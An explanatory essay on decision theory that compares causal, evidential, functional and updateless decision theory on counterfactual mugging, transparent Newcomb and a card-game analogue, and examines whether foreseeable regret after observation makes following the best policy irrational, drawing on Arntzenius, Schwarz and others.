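# Regret after observation as an objection to following the best policy

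## What do counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb ask of an agent?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. An agent has seen a fair coin land tails, and a stranger who is good at predicting people asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay on tails. Some theorists think she should pay, because being willing to pay was to her advantage before the toss. Others think she should refuse, because the coin has already landed tails and paying would only lose her $100.

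Critics of paying also object that the agent can foresee her regret. She knows, even as she pays, that refusing would leave her better off, and the critics think it irrational to make a choice when one can see such regret coming. Defenders of paying answer that this kind of regret has no bearing on whether the choice was rational. The same dispute arises in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where an agent sees $1,000 that she could take, but the best plan she could have made beforehand was to leave it.

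### Acts and policies

Most decision theories rank options by expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome under the option. A ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails is worth 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $0 = $5. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses dollars in place of utility, which works if the agent cares only about money and values each extra dollar as much as the last.

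An act is something the agent does, such as handing over $100. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing she might observe, such as "pay if the coin lands tails". A policy judged ex ante, before she learns the facts, is worth the average of what it brings her over everything she might observe, including observations she never makes. An act judged ex post, after she learns them, is worth only what it brings her in her actual situation.

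Judging an agent's policy and judging her individual acts usually give the same answer. The best umbrella policy is to take one when rain is forecast, and on a morning when rain is forecast, taking one is also the best act. The two agree because what she does on wet mornings doesn't affect her dry ones. The agreement breaks down when someone sets her payoffs in one situation according to what he expects her to do in another, as the predictor does in counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb. The act that the best policy prescribes (the policy-optimal choice) can then leave her worse off than another act would in the situation where she has to perform it.

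### Four theories of choice

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. When she evaluates an act, she varies only what the act would cause and holds everything else fixed, including the past. She maximises E[U | do(a), x], where U is utility, a is the act and x is what she has observed. The operator do(a), from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, sets the act to a and cuts the links between the act and its usual causes.

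Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value, E[U | a, x]. This is the same formula as before without the "do". A past event that her act cannot influence may still count in the act's favour if the act would be a sign that the event took place. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes this as picking the action with "the best news value".

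Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent thinks of her choice as the output of a decision procedure, much as 7336 is a calculator's output for 6288 + 1048. Two sound calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer though neither affects the other, and a good predictor's model of the agent likewise gives the same answer as she does. She therefore chooses the output that would have the best consequences everywhere it matters, including in predictions of it. In simplified notation, she maximises E[U | do(FDT(x) = a)]. She no longer uses the observation x to revise her probabilities, only to identify which of her outputs she is choosing. It is mathematically impossible for a fixed procedure to give an output other than its real one, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how, in general, to work out what would follow if it did.

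Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent chooses the policy that is best by her prior probabilities and follows it whatever she observes. Dai (2009) introduced the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. As McAllister (2011) describes it in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent first calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, without using any input. When an input arrives, she looks up the output that the best mapping assigns to it. In Dai's original version, the agent scores possible outputs for the input she received instead of whole mappings, but this difference does not affect the cases here.

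### Newcomb's problem, with the box closed and then open

Robert Nozick brought Newcomb's problem into philosophy in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is closed. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in B if he expected the agent to take only B, and left it empty if he expected her to take both boxes. Nothing she does now can change what is in B.

A follower of EDT treats her act as evidence about whether B is full. If she takes only B, the chance that it is full is 99%, so the act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, the chance is 1%, and the act is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only B. A follower of CDT starts from some probability p that B is full, which her act cannot change. Taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both. FDT gives the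 same figures as EDT for a different reason. The agent supposes that her decision procedure has a given output, and the predictor's forecast varies with that output. A follower of UDT also takes only B. She observes nothing that bears on the contents, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act.

In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher's 2006 work, she can see into B as well. Her choice may now depend on what she sees, so the predictor's rule has to specify which case it concerns. He fills B if and only if he expects her to take only B *on seeing it full*. Whatever she would do in front of a full box, he again has a 99% chance of predicting it correctly.

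Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, states the case without specifying that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing box B full. For many purposes this omission doesn't matter. But if the predictor simply forecast what she will end up doing, an agent who takes only B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty would make either forecast come true, so the description of the case wouldn't determine which one he makes. An agent who does the reverse would falsify any forecast. If the predictor instead forecasts what she would do on seeing B full, each policy has a definite value.

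There are two things she might see and two acts open to her each time, hence four policies.

| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | Expected value before she looks |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
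| Take both | Take only B | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

The best policy is to take only B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. On average, this earns $979,010 more than always taking both boxes and $10 more than always taking only B. The $10 comes from the rare cases where the predictor leaves B empty by mistake and the agent can still take the $1,000.

If the agent sees that the box is full, she gets the million whichever act she chooses, and she only has to decide whether to take the $1,000 as well. The best policy is to leave it.

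### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb, an agent who follows the best policy at least ends up with a million dollars, but in counterfactual mugging she can lose money and get nothing in return. Nesov (2009), *Counterfactual Mugging*, another LessWrong post, describes a predictor called Omega, who tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. On heads, he gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid on tails.

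Nesov sets up the case to rule out easy answers. Omega is perfectly honest and can work out what the agent would have done even in a situation that never arose. She will never meet Omega again, so paying does not earn her a reputation or a better deal next time. The coin is deterministic, so she can't suppose that another version of her is collecting the $10,000 in a parallel branch of reality. She first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed. With notice, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused, which would have made paying the $100 cheaper than refusing.

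Before the toss, an agent who would pay on tails can expect 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. An agent who would refuse can expect $0, since Omega takes nothing from her on tails and gives her nothing on heads. After the coin lands tails, an agent loses $100 if she pays and nothing if she refuses.

Omega need not be infallible for this. Let a be the probability that he forecasts correctly, whichever policy she has. Paying is then worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × a × $10,000, or 5,000a − 50 dollars. Refusing is worth something too, because he may wrongly take her for a payer on heads: 0.5 × (1 − a) × $10,000, or 5,000 − 5,000a dollars. Paying is the better policy when

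5,000a − 50 > 5,000 − 5,000a,

which means a > 0.505. At 99% accuracy the values are $4,900 and $50, and at 50.5% they are equal.

Dai, who works through counterfactual mugging with the sides of the coin swapped, gives the condition that choosing to pay must make a forecast of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". With these stakes the margin is one percentage point, because a policy of paying costs $50 on average and each extra percentage point on the chance of a favourable forecast is worth $50. Transparent Newcomb requires even less accuracy from the predictor, since leaving the $1,000 on seeing B full beats always taking both boxes once accuracy passes about 50.025%. In both cases, the best policy conflicts with the best act even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

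A similar puzzle predates Nesov's post. A comment on the post quotes the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who in 2007 described a puzzle from Joshua von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley, about a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god each day. Von Korff's solution, which resembled UDT, was to plan all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility as it stands now, and to stick to the plan.

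### What each theory recommends

| | Newcomb, B closed | Transparent Newcomb, B seen full | Counterfactual mugging, tails seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both | Take both | Refuse |
| EDT | Take only B | Take both | Refuse |
| FDT | Take only B | Take only B | Pay |
| UDT | Take only B | Take only B | Pay |

EDT recommends taking only box B when B is closed, because the agent's act is evidence about its contents. Once she can see the million, her act gives her no further evidence about it, so she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, this assumes she gives both acts some chance of happening, because EDT cannot evaluate an act to which she assigns probability zero. EDT also tells her not to pay in counterfactual mugging once she has seen tails. Paying may well be evidence that Omega predicted she would pay,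 but that prediction earns her money only on heads.

When a follower of FDT sees that B is full, her calculation still includes situations she is not in. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw B empty. If her output on seeing B full is to take only B, the predictor will probably have filled it, and she expects $990,000 + 0.01q × $1,000. If her output on seeing B full is to take both, the predictor will probably have left it empty, and she expects $10,010 + 0.99q × $1,000. Taking only B is better for every value of q, and at q = 1 the two sums are the $990,010 and $11,000 in the table of policies. In counterfactual mugging, the same method keeps heads and tails at 50% each even though she has seen tails, so she expects $4,950 from paying and $0 from refusing.

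MacDermott and colleagues say FDT reaches its verdict on the transparent boxes because it doesn't condition on what the agent has seen, not because of its unusual view of what depends on her choice. A version of CDT that chose policies without conditioning on observations would also leave the $1,000. One can therefore accept an ordinary account of cause and effect and still favor paying.

A follower of any of the four theories would bind herself before the coin was tossed, or before the predictor made his forecast, if she could. LessWrong's page on counterfactual mugging describes this as common ground and limits the dispute to the case where the agent made no commitment beforehand and must decide after seeing tails.

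## What counts as regret after observation, and when does it conflict with the best policy?

Someone who says that an agent regrets paying in counterfactual mugging might mean that she feels bad about it, that she had bad luck, or that she had reason, when she chose, to think another option was better. People who choose well can still feel bad or have bad luck, so only the third kind of regret could show that her choice was irrational.

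### The feeling, the lost bet and the shortfall

Philosophers who write about regret usually mean the emotion. McQueen (2017), in *When Should we Regret?*, follows Bernard Williams in taking its central thought to be something like "how much better if it had been otherwise". McQueen focuses on agent regret, in which a person is pained by her own decision and reproaches herself for it. She should reject the feeling, McQueen argues, if reasons available to her at the time justified the decision. For example, Sam, who loves trying new food, orders an exotic dish and gets sick. She couldn't have known this would happen, so she shouldn't reproach herself. David knows that he reacts badly to alcohol but orders a strong cocktail to impress his date. He should accept his regret, because he had all the relevant information when he ordered. Schroeder (2019), in *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*,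 explains the role of anticipated regret in major life decisions by the importance of narrative in how people understand themselves.

Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, observes that people may learn after a decision that another option would have been preferable. This can give them a sense of loss, and they may accept a lower financial return to avoid it. Bell adds this motive to expected utility theory to explain choices that seem to violate the theory, and suggests that the theory may then also give better advice. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar "regret theory" in the same year.

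The feelings of the agent in counterfactual mugging can be measured in dollars in the same way. Suppose she would give up a further k dollars to avoid feeling bad about paying on tails. The policy of paying is then worth 0.5 × (−$100 − k) + 0.5 × $10,000, which is above zero as long as k is below $9,900. If k is higher than that, she does better to plan on refusing, and a defender of paying can agree. The dispute is about an agent whose payoffs already include any bad feelings.

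Bad luck needs a separate measure, and Savage (1972) gives one in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He defines the loss of an act as the most a person could have got had she known the facts, minus what the act brings her given those facts. If she learned the facts afterwards, he says, the loss would measure her cause for regret. But he avoids the word "regret" because he finds it "charged with emotion" and likely to suggest that she always learns the facts.

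One of his examples is an even-money bet of one unit. If she takes the bet and it fails, her loss is 1. If she declines and it would have won, her loss is also 1. Either choice can leave her with a loss, so a loss is not a sign that she chose badly.

The shortfall depends on what she knew when she chose. Suppose a ticket costs $6 and pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads. Its expected value is $5, so buying it is $1 worse in expectation than not buying. If the coin lands heads, she gains $4 and has no loss in Savage's sense, but buying was still a mistake. If the ticket costs $4, buying is the right choice even if the coin then lands tails.

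Schwarz's blog post *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* describes a scale that connects the two measures. At one end, an act is right given the information the agent has. At the other, it is right given all the facts. Between them, it is right given her information plus some further facts. For most gambles, the right act differs between the two ends. But an agent who has seen tails, or seen that box B is full, already knows everything that affects her payoff, so the ends coincide. Paying is $100 worse than refusing on either measure, and she won't learn anything later that changes this. A critic can therefore excuse a lost bet and still object to paying.

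### Regret and loss in symbols

Let u(a, x) be the expected payoff of act a for an agent who has observed x, with everything that the act does not cause held fixed, including any forecast that a predictor has already made. The post-observation regret of a is the gap between a and the best act open to her:

R(a, x) = max over b of u(b, x) − u(a, x).

Regret after observation is zero for the best act and positive for any worse one. Paying after tails has a regret of $0 − (−$100) = $100. Taking only B when B is full has a regret of $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 = $1,000. EDT gives the same two figures, but FDT gives different ones.

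A policy, written π, needs a measure that covers everything the agent might observe. Let P(x | π) be the chance that an agent with policy π observes x, and U(x | π) her expected payoff when she does. The value of the policy before any observation is

V(π) = Σ P(x | π) × U(x | π),

where the sum runs over all the observations she might make. The ex ante loss of π is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy:

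L(π) = max over π′ of V(π′) − V(π).

In counterfactual mugging, the best policy before the coin toss is to pay, which leaves a regret of $100 whenever the coin lands tails. Refusing leaves no regret after observation, but its expected value before the toss is $4,950 lower.

### Why the two usually agree

In most decisions, as in the umbrella example, what the agent would do on observing x affects neither her chance of observing x nor her payoffs on observing something else. The value of a policy is then

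V(π) = Σ P(x) × u(π(x), x),

where π(x) is the act that the policy prescribes at x. Each term of the sum depends on one prescribed act and on nothing else in the policy.

The best policy leaves no regret at any observation that has a chance of occurring. Suppose it left a positive regret R at some observation x with a chance P(x) above zero. Switching to the best act at x, and changing nothing else, would raise the term for x by P(x) × R and leave all the other terms the same. The new policy would then be worth more than the best one, which is impossible.

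The same reasoning shows that the ex ante loss of any policy equals its average post-observation regret, because the best policy takes the best act after each observation. Suppose the forecast is rain on 30% of mornings and is always right, getting wet is as bad as losing $10, and carrying an umbrella is as bad as losing $2. Leaving the umbrella at home on one of those mornings has a regret of $8. Someone who always does so has an ex ante loss of 0.3 × $8 = $2.40 a day.

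For the best policy to leave regret, then, something outside the term for x has to depend on what the agent would do at x. If she switches from act a to the best act at x, the value of her policy changes by

P(x) × R(a, x) + D,

where P(x) is the chance of x under the old policy, and D collects every other change that the switch brings about. If the old policy was the best, this sum cannot be positive, so D must be a loss at least as big as P(x) × R(a, x). Dependence alone is not enough. If Omega rewarded people he expected to refuse, D would be a gain, and the best policy would agree with the best act.

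### How the dependence works in the two cases

In counterfactual mugging, an agent who switches from paying to refusing on tails has an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 = $50. She also loses the $10,000 on heads, an expected loss of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, so the switch lowers her policy's expected value by $4,950. The coin is fair whatever her policy is, and D comes entirely from the payoff at the outcome she did not observe.

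In transparent Newcomb, the payoffs in front of a full box and an empty one are fixed, and D comes from the chances of seeing each. The best policy is to take only B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Under this policy she sees a full box 99% of the time, so switching to both boxes when B is full gains 0.99 × $1,000 = $990. But the switch also cuts the chance that B is full from 99% to 1%. A full box is worth $1,000,000 more than an empty one to someone who takes both, so she loses 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $980,000. The net loss is $979,010.

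The payoffs depend on the agent's rule for acting. The act itself may never take place, since an agent whose coin lands heads is never asked for $100. MacDermott and colleagues make this a general principle for setting up such problems: an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, not on her decision.

### A card game with no supernatural predictor

The conflict can arise even when no one has Omega's powers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems in reasoning about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes a card game in which an opponent who knows the player well is enough to create it.

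Alice gets a card at random, either high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants p to be as low as possible. Bob loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he believes the card is high with probability q, his expected loss is (1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)², which is smallest at p = q, so he does best to say what he believes. He is good at reasoning about Alice, but he is in the next room and can't see her face.

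Suppose that Bob knows Alice's policy. She has four to choose from.

| With a low card | With a high card | Loss if low | Loss if high | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | Hide | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Reveal | Hide | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Reveal | Reveal | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Hide | Reveal | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

If she always hides her card, Bob learns nothing and says 0.5, which costs her 0.5² = $0.25 each time. Under any other policy he can work out which card she has.

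Now suppose she has a low card and her policy is always to hide. Showing the card would cost her nothing, but hiding it costs her $0.25 because Bob will say 0.5. Hiding therefore has a post-observation regret of $0.25, and she knows this for certain before she acts. If she switched to revealing low cards, she would save $0.25 in the half of cases where her card is low, or $0.125 on average. But Bob would then take a hidden card to be high, so she would lose an extra $0.75 in the half of cases where her card is high, or $0.375 on average. Overall, the switch would cost her an average of $0.25.

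Demski and Garrabrant say the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Drawing a low card corresponds to seeing tails, and hiding it corresponds to paying. In return, Alice gets a smaller loss in a situation she is not in. They describe this as the ability to keep a secret. Ordinary secrets work the same way. If an employee refuses to say whether she is looking for another job only when she is looking for one, her refusal gives the answer away.

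Bob can be fallible, but he has to know Alice's policy better than Omega has to know the agent's in counterfactual mugging. Suppose he is unsure whether she always hides her card or reveals only low cards, and assigns probability a to her actual policy. High cards stay hidden under both policies, but low cards stay hidden only if she always hides. If she always hides, Bob says 1/(1 + a), and she loses 1/(1 + a)² on average. If she reveals low cards, he says 1/(2 − a) when a card is hidden, and her average loss is half of 1/(2 − a)². Always hiding is better only when a is above about 0.76, compared with 0.505 in counterfactual mugging. The threshold is higher here because Alice gives up $0.25 to save at most $0.75, while a payer in counterfactual mugging risks $100 for the sake of $10,000.

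The conflict would disappear if Bob had to choose his answer without knowing anything about Alice's policy. Savage analyses poker as a game in which each player secretly chooses a policy for what he will do in every situation. If Bob has secretly fixed the number he will give for a hidden card, Alice can reveal her low cards without losing more when her card is high. Her best policy is then to reveal low cards and hide high ones, and it leaves no regret.

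Here are the averages for all three cases, with 99% accuracy in transparent Newcomb and a Bob who knows Alice's policy.

| Policy | Average post-observation regret | Ex ante loss |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging: pay | $50 | $0 |
| Counterfactual mugging: refuse | $0 | $4,950 |
| Transparent Newcomb: take only B if it is full, both if it is empty | $990 | $0 |
| Transparent Newcomb: always take both | $0 | $979,010 |
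| Card game: always hide | $0.125 | $0 |
| Card game: reveal low cards, hide high ones | $0 | $0.25 |

In an ordinary problem, the two columns of figures would be the same. Here, the ex ante loss from a policy that leaves no regret is large compared with the best policy's average regret.

### Who foresees the regret, and when

Before the coin is tossed, an agent who plans to pay has a 50% chance of a $100 regret and a 50% chance of receiving $10,000 with nothing to regret, much like someone about to make a good bet. Once she has seen tails, the chance of regret is 100%. Only her knowledge has changed, since her policy and the regret it leads to on tails are the same as before. The regret is foreseeable, in the sense that she is certain of it, when she hands over the money but not when she forms the plan.

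In transparent Newcomb, an agent who plans to leave the $1,000 beside a full box has a 99% chance of seeing a full box and regretting her plan. With a perfect predictor, she would be certain of this regret even while planning. The plan would still be worth $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for always taking both boxes. People disagree about whether being certain of the regret in advance makes leaving the $1,000 irrational.

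### Dynamic consistency

Most people expect that it makes sense to carry out a good plan. Schwarz (2021) states this as a principle called Dynamic Consistency in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post about Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Under this principle, a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable if it would be a rational choice for someone who could pick among whole plans. It is implementable if she could rationally do what the plan says at each point where she has to act.

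Schwarz lists conditions under which one might expect the principle to hold: the agent's basic desires don't change, she revises her beliefs by conditioning on what she learns and knows that she does, and she knows that she will choose rationally whenever she has to act. The agent in counterfactual mugging can meet all of these conditions and still violate the principle. If she follows CDT and can pick a plan before Omega makes his forecast, paying on tails is choosable, but it is not implementable once she has seen tails. Schwarz's list omits the condition that the proof about regret relied on, that her payoffs in one situation don't depend on what she would do in another.

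Whether a follower of CDT can choose a plan also depends on when she chooses. If Omega has already made his forecast, her plan can't influence it, so she sees no gain in planning to pay, even before she knows how the coin landed. Followers of UDT keep their acts consistent with their plans by never revising the probabilities they use to compare policies.

An agent can fail the principle even when no predictor sets one of her payoffs according to what she does elsewhere. Schwarz describes someone who prefers option A to option B overall but would prefer option B whatever the answer to some question turned out to be. She would like to choose A and stick to it, but if she then learned the answer, she would pay a small fee to switch. A follower of EDT has preferences like these in Newcomb's problem when box B is closed. She takes one box but would prefer both whatever she found inside box B.

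Schwarz uses Ahmed's case Newcomb Insurance to argue that violating Dynamic Consistency may not be a fault. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. After choosing her boxes, but before she sees inside, she must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. She is almost certain that he was right.

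| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet that he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet that he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, the agent should bet that the predictor was right. If she knows this and is confident that he expected her to take one box, she should take one, because this brings her $125 and taking both would bring her $25. But in each column, the plan in the last row pays $50 more than what she does. In the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, she should carry out the plan in the first row even though she knows that the plan in the last row would have been better.

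Schwarz thinks the agent has done nothing wrong. When she chooses her boxes, she has no direct control over how she will bet, and she should treat her later act as if it were another person's. Similarly, two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Judging her by the best plan assumes that she controls both choices at once, which is true only if she makes them at the same time.

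He also denies that she regrets taking one box. If she had taken both, she could have made $175 by betting against the predictor, but she would still have bet that the prediction was right and got $25. A sound measure of regret has to use the later choices she would in fact have made. By that measure, she has no post-observation regret at either step.

She also has no ex ante loss as defined above. With a predictor who is almost always right, the plan she carries out is worth about $125 and the one that supposedly beats it is worth about −$25, because an agent who takes both boxes is usually in the right-hand column. The last row is worth more only if one holds the forecast fixed when comparing plans, as CDT does once the predictor has made it. In Newcomb Insurance, therefore, CDT's ranking of plans conflicts with its ranking of acts, and she follows the best policy.

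Schwarz's appeal to control extends naturally to counterfactual mugging, though he does not discuss that case. After tails, the agent controls whether she hands over $100, but nothing she does will bring about the $10,000. On this view, the plan to pay was good while she could still influence the forecast, but it gives her no reason to pay now that she can't. The analogy is not exact, since what she can't control in Newcomb Insurance is another of her own acts, rather than a payment in a situation that never arose. A defender of paying would reject the premise that only what she can still bring about should count.

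## Is it irrational to choose what one can foresee regretting?

Critics who object to choosing what one can foresee regretting have to explain what is wrong with it. They usually start from Newcomb's problem with box B closed, where an agent who takes only B will wish she had taken both, whatever she finds inside.

### The friend who can see into the box

Suppose box B has a glass back and a friend of the agent stands behind it. He can see whether the million is there, and he wants her to leave with as much money as possible. Whether B is full or empty, he hopes she takes both boxes, because she then gets $1,000 more than if she takes only B. Even if he can't speak to her, she knows he would tell her to take both.

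This story has several versions. In Scientific American (1974), other people can see into the box from the far side. In Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the player's wife is behind the glass and wants the player to take both. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?*, credits the friend to Drescher. Carlsmith thinks the agent should take only B, but he finds the argument for taking both tempting, especially if the predictor is the agent's great-grandfather, who is long dead and was right only about 80% of the time. At that accuracy, EDT still recommends taking only B, which has an expected value of $800,000, compared with $201,000 for taking both.

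Once the agent opens B, she will know what the friend knows. If she takes only B, her post-observation regret will be $1,000 whether the box is full or empty, so she can be sure of the regret before she chooses.

### Piaf's maxim and Desire Reflection

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) generalizes this into a principle he calls Piaf's maxim, after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien". According to the maxim, a rational person cannot foresee that she will regret her decision.

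His exact version copies a principle about belief from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which Arntzenius calls Belief Reflection. Suppose someone will hear a weather forecast tonight. She thinks it equally likely that the forecast will leave her 80% confident of rain and that it will leave her 20% confident. Then she should be 50% confident now. If she were 90% confident, she would be expecting the forecast to lower her confidence, and she should lower it already. Desire Reflection is the same principle for desires:

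Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X)).

Des₁(X) is how desirable an option X is to an agent now, Des₂(X) is how desirable it will be to her later, and E₁ is the expected value by her present probabilities. Des₁(X) should equal E₁(Des₂(X)), the desirability she now expects X to have for her later.

Arntzenius's principle allows tastes to change. Someone who likes bananas today may know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. She violates the principle only if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch and knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch. It may make no sense to ask whether a desire is exactly as strong on Tuesday as it was on Monday, so he requires only that some permissible way of putting numbers on her desires satisfy the equation. He sets aside puzzles about infinite quantities and about beliefs about one's own place in the world. For his argument he needs only Weak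 Desire Reflection, the claim that merely learning something and conditioning on it should not lead her to violate the principle.

To support the general principle, Arntzenius describes a customer whose stall gives her orange juice every morning. Today she would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead the day after tomorrow, but she knows that tomorrow she will be willing to pay 10 cents to switch back to juice. The stallholder can charge her for the switch and then charge her again to undo it. Arntzenius concedes that a customer who foresees this can refuse the first trade, but he still finds such desires deeply worrying, as he does circular preferences.

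Arntzenius argues for the weak principle by returning to the informed friend, who has the same initial beliefs and values as the agent but has learned something he may not pass on. The friend may only advise her how to act, and Arntzenius thinks she should surely follow his advice. Her future self is such a friend if it differs from her only in having learned more. The agent should therefore want now what she expects her future self to want, on average.

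### Why EDT violates the principle and CDT does not

Arntzenius tests the theories on a Newcomb problem with small sums. One box holds $1. A closed box holds $10 if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected Mary to take only that box, and otherwise holds nothing. Mary types her choice into a computer, and an hour later someone reads it and gives her the money. In between, she sees what is in the boxes. She doesn't fully trust her memory of what she typed, so she can still ask how good it would be to have made either choice. These are her values according to EDT:

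| | Take only the closed box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Before she sees the contents | $9 | $2 |
| After she sees $10 in the closed box | $10 | $11 |
| After she sees nothing in it | $0 | $1 |
| Average of the two sights, if equally likely | $5 | $6 |

If she starts out undecided between the two choices, she will think the two sights equally likely, but the main point doesn't depend on the odds. When she types, she prefers taking one box, and she already knows she will prefer taking both whatever she sees. Changing the scale on which she measures her desires can't remove a reversal like this.

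The reversal comes from the probabilities that EDT uses. Before Mary looks, the probability of the $10 is 90% given that she takes one box and 10% given that she takes both. After she looks, it is either 100% given each choice or 0% given each. Belief Reflection keeps her ordinary probabilities stable on average, but it doesn't do this for probabilities that are conditional on an act. In symbols, the value that EDT gives an act a before she observes anything is

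V(a) = Σ P(x | a) × V(a, x),

where x runs over what she might see and V(a, x) is the value of the act once she has seen it. The value she expects to give it later is

Σ P(x) × V(a, x).

The two sums are equal if her act is no evidence about what she will see. In Newcomb's problem it is strong evidence.

A follower of CDT uses her ordinary probability that the $10 is there. If it is 50%, taking one box is worth $5 to her and taking both is worth $6, as in the last row of the table. She expects these values to stay the same on average, so she satisfies the principle. Arntzenius extends the result to a world with real chance events, provided that the agent's description of the possible situations is detailed enough to fix the chance of each outcome given each act, and that what she learns concerns the time before she acts. CDT doesn't always obey Piaf's maxim, however. Arntzenius argues that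 followers of CDT break it when deciding on an act is itself evidence that the act will go badly, which Joyce (2009) discusses as the problem of unratifiable acts.

Belief Reflection is also a problem for a more cautious reason to take one box. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, would take only the closed box if they couldn't rule out that their choice influences the prediction. If the box became transparent, they would take both, because they would then be more confident that the contents don't depend on their choice. But they can foresee this change, and if looking would make them more confident whatever they saw, they should already be more confident before they look, unless looking itself makes the contents independent of their choice.

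### Good bets and bad ones

Someone can satisfy Desire Reflection and still choose badly. Arntzenius imagines Harry, who must bet on a baseball game between the Yankees and the Red Sox, which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Harry should bet on the Yankees, because that bet has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and the other has an expected value of −$0.70.

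But suppose Harry divides the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", and gives each a fixed probability. If he wins, he would rather have bet on the Red Sox, and the same is true if he loses. So he bets on the Red Sox every time. His desires are stable on average, and he loses 70 cents a game.

Arntzenius's diagnosis is that Harry's possibilities are correlated with his choice, since people who bet on the Yankees mostly win and people who bet on the Red Sox mostly lose. He says one should normally avoid such possibilities. But "the box is full" and "the box is empty" are also correlated with the choice in Newcomb's problem, and he thinks they are the right ones to use there. He allows this exception because avoiding them would conflict with Weak Desire Reflection, which he gives priority. A defender of EDT can question that priority, since taking both boxes also gives a lower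 average return.

The familiar objection to CDT, "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?", is that people who take one box foreseeably end up with more money. Arntzenius answers with a case in which followers of EDT foreseeably end up with less. Mary, who follows EDT, is repeatedly offered Harry's two bets, and each time a perfect predictor first tells her whether she will win or lose. If he says she will lose, she would lose $2 by betting on the Yankees but only $1 by betting on the Red Sox. If he says she will win, she would win $2 on the Red Sox but only $1 on the Yankees. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a follower of CDT bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

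Ahmed and Price (2011) reply in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* that the example is subtly incoherent and averages over the wrong population of acts. Among the games that Mary knows she will lose, betting on the Red Sox does cost her less. Even so, the example fits Arntzenius's complaint about EDT. Before the announcement she prefers the Yankees bet, and she knows that she will prefer the Red Sox bet whatever the predictor says. She hears the prediction before she bets, so this reversal can't be dismissed as a wish about the past.

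Arntzenius's other answer uses the transparent Newcomb problem, in which followers of EDT and CDT find one box empty and take both boxes. He calls the people who find that box full "insane", and thinks their wealth hardly shows that they are more rational. Schwarz notes in *Why ain'cha rich?* that a follower of FDT would be one of them.

### The lottery ticket and the hope at breakfast

Schwarz had argued against the principle in a 2008 blog post, *Desire Reflection*. In his example, Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1 that has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy it, an administrative error gives her a 0.01% chance of the prize anyway. Buying is worth $499 on average and not buying 10 cents, so she should buy.

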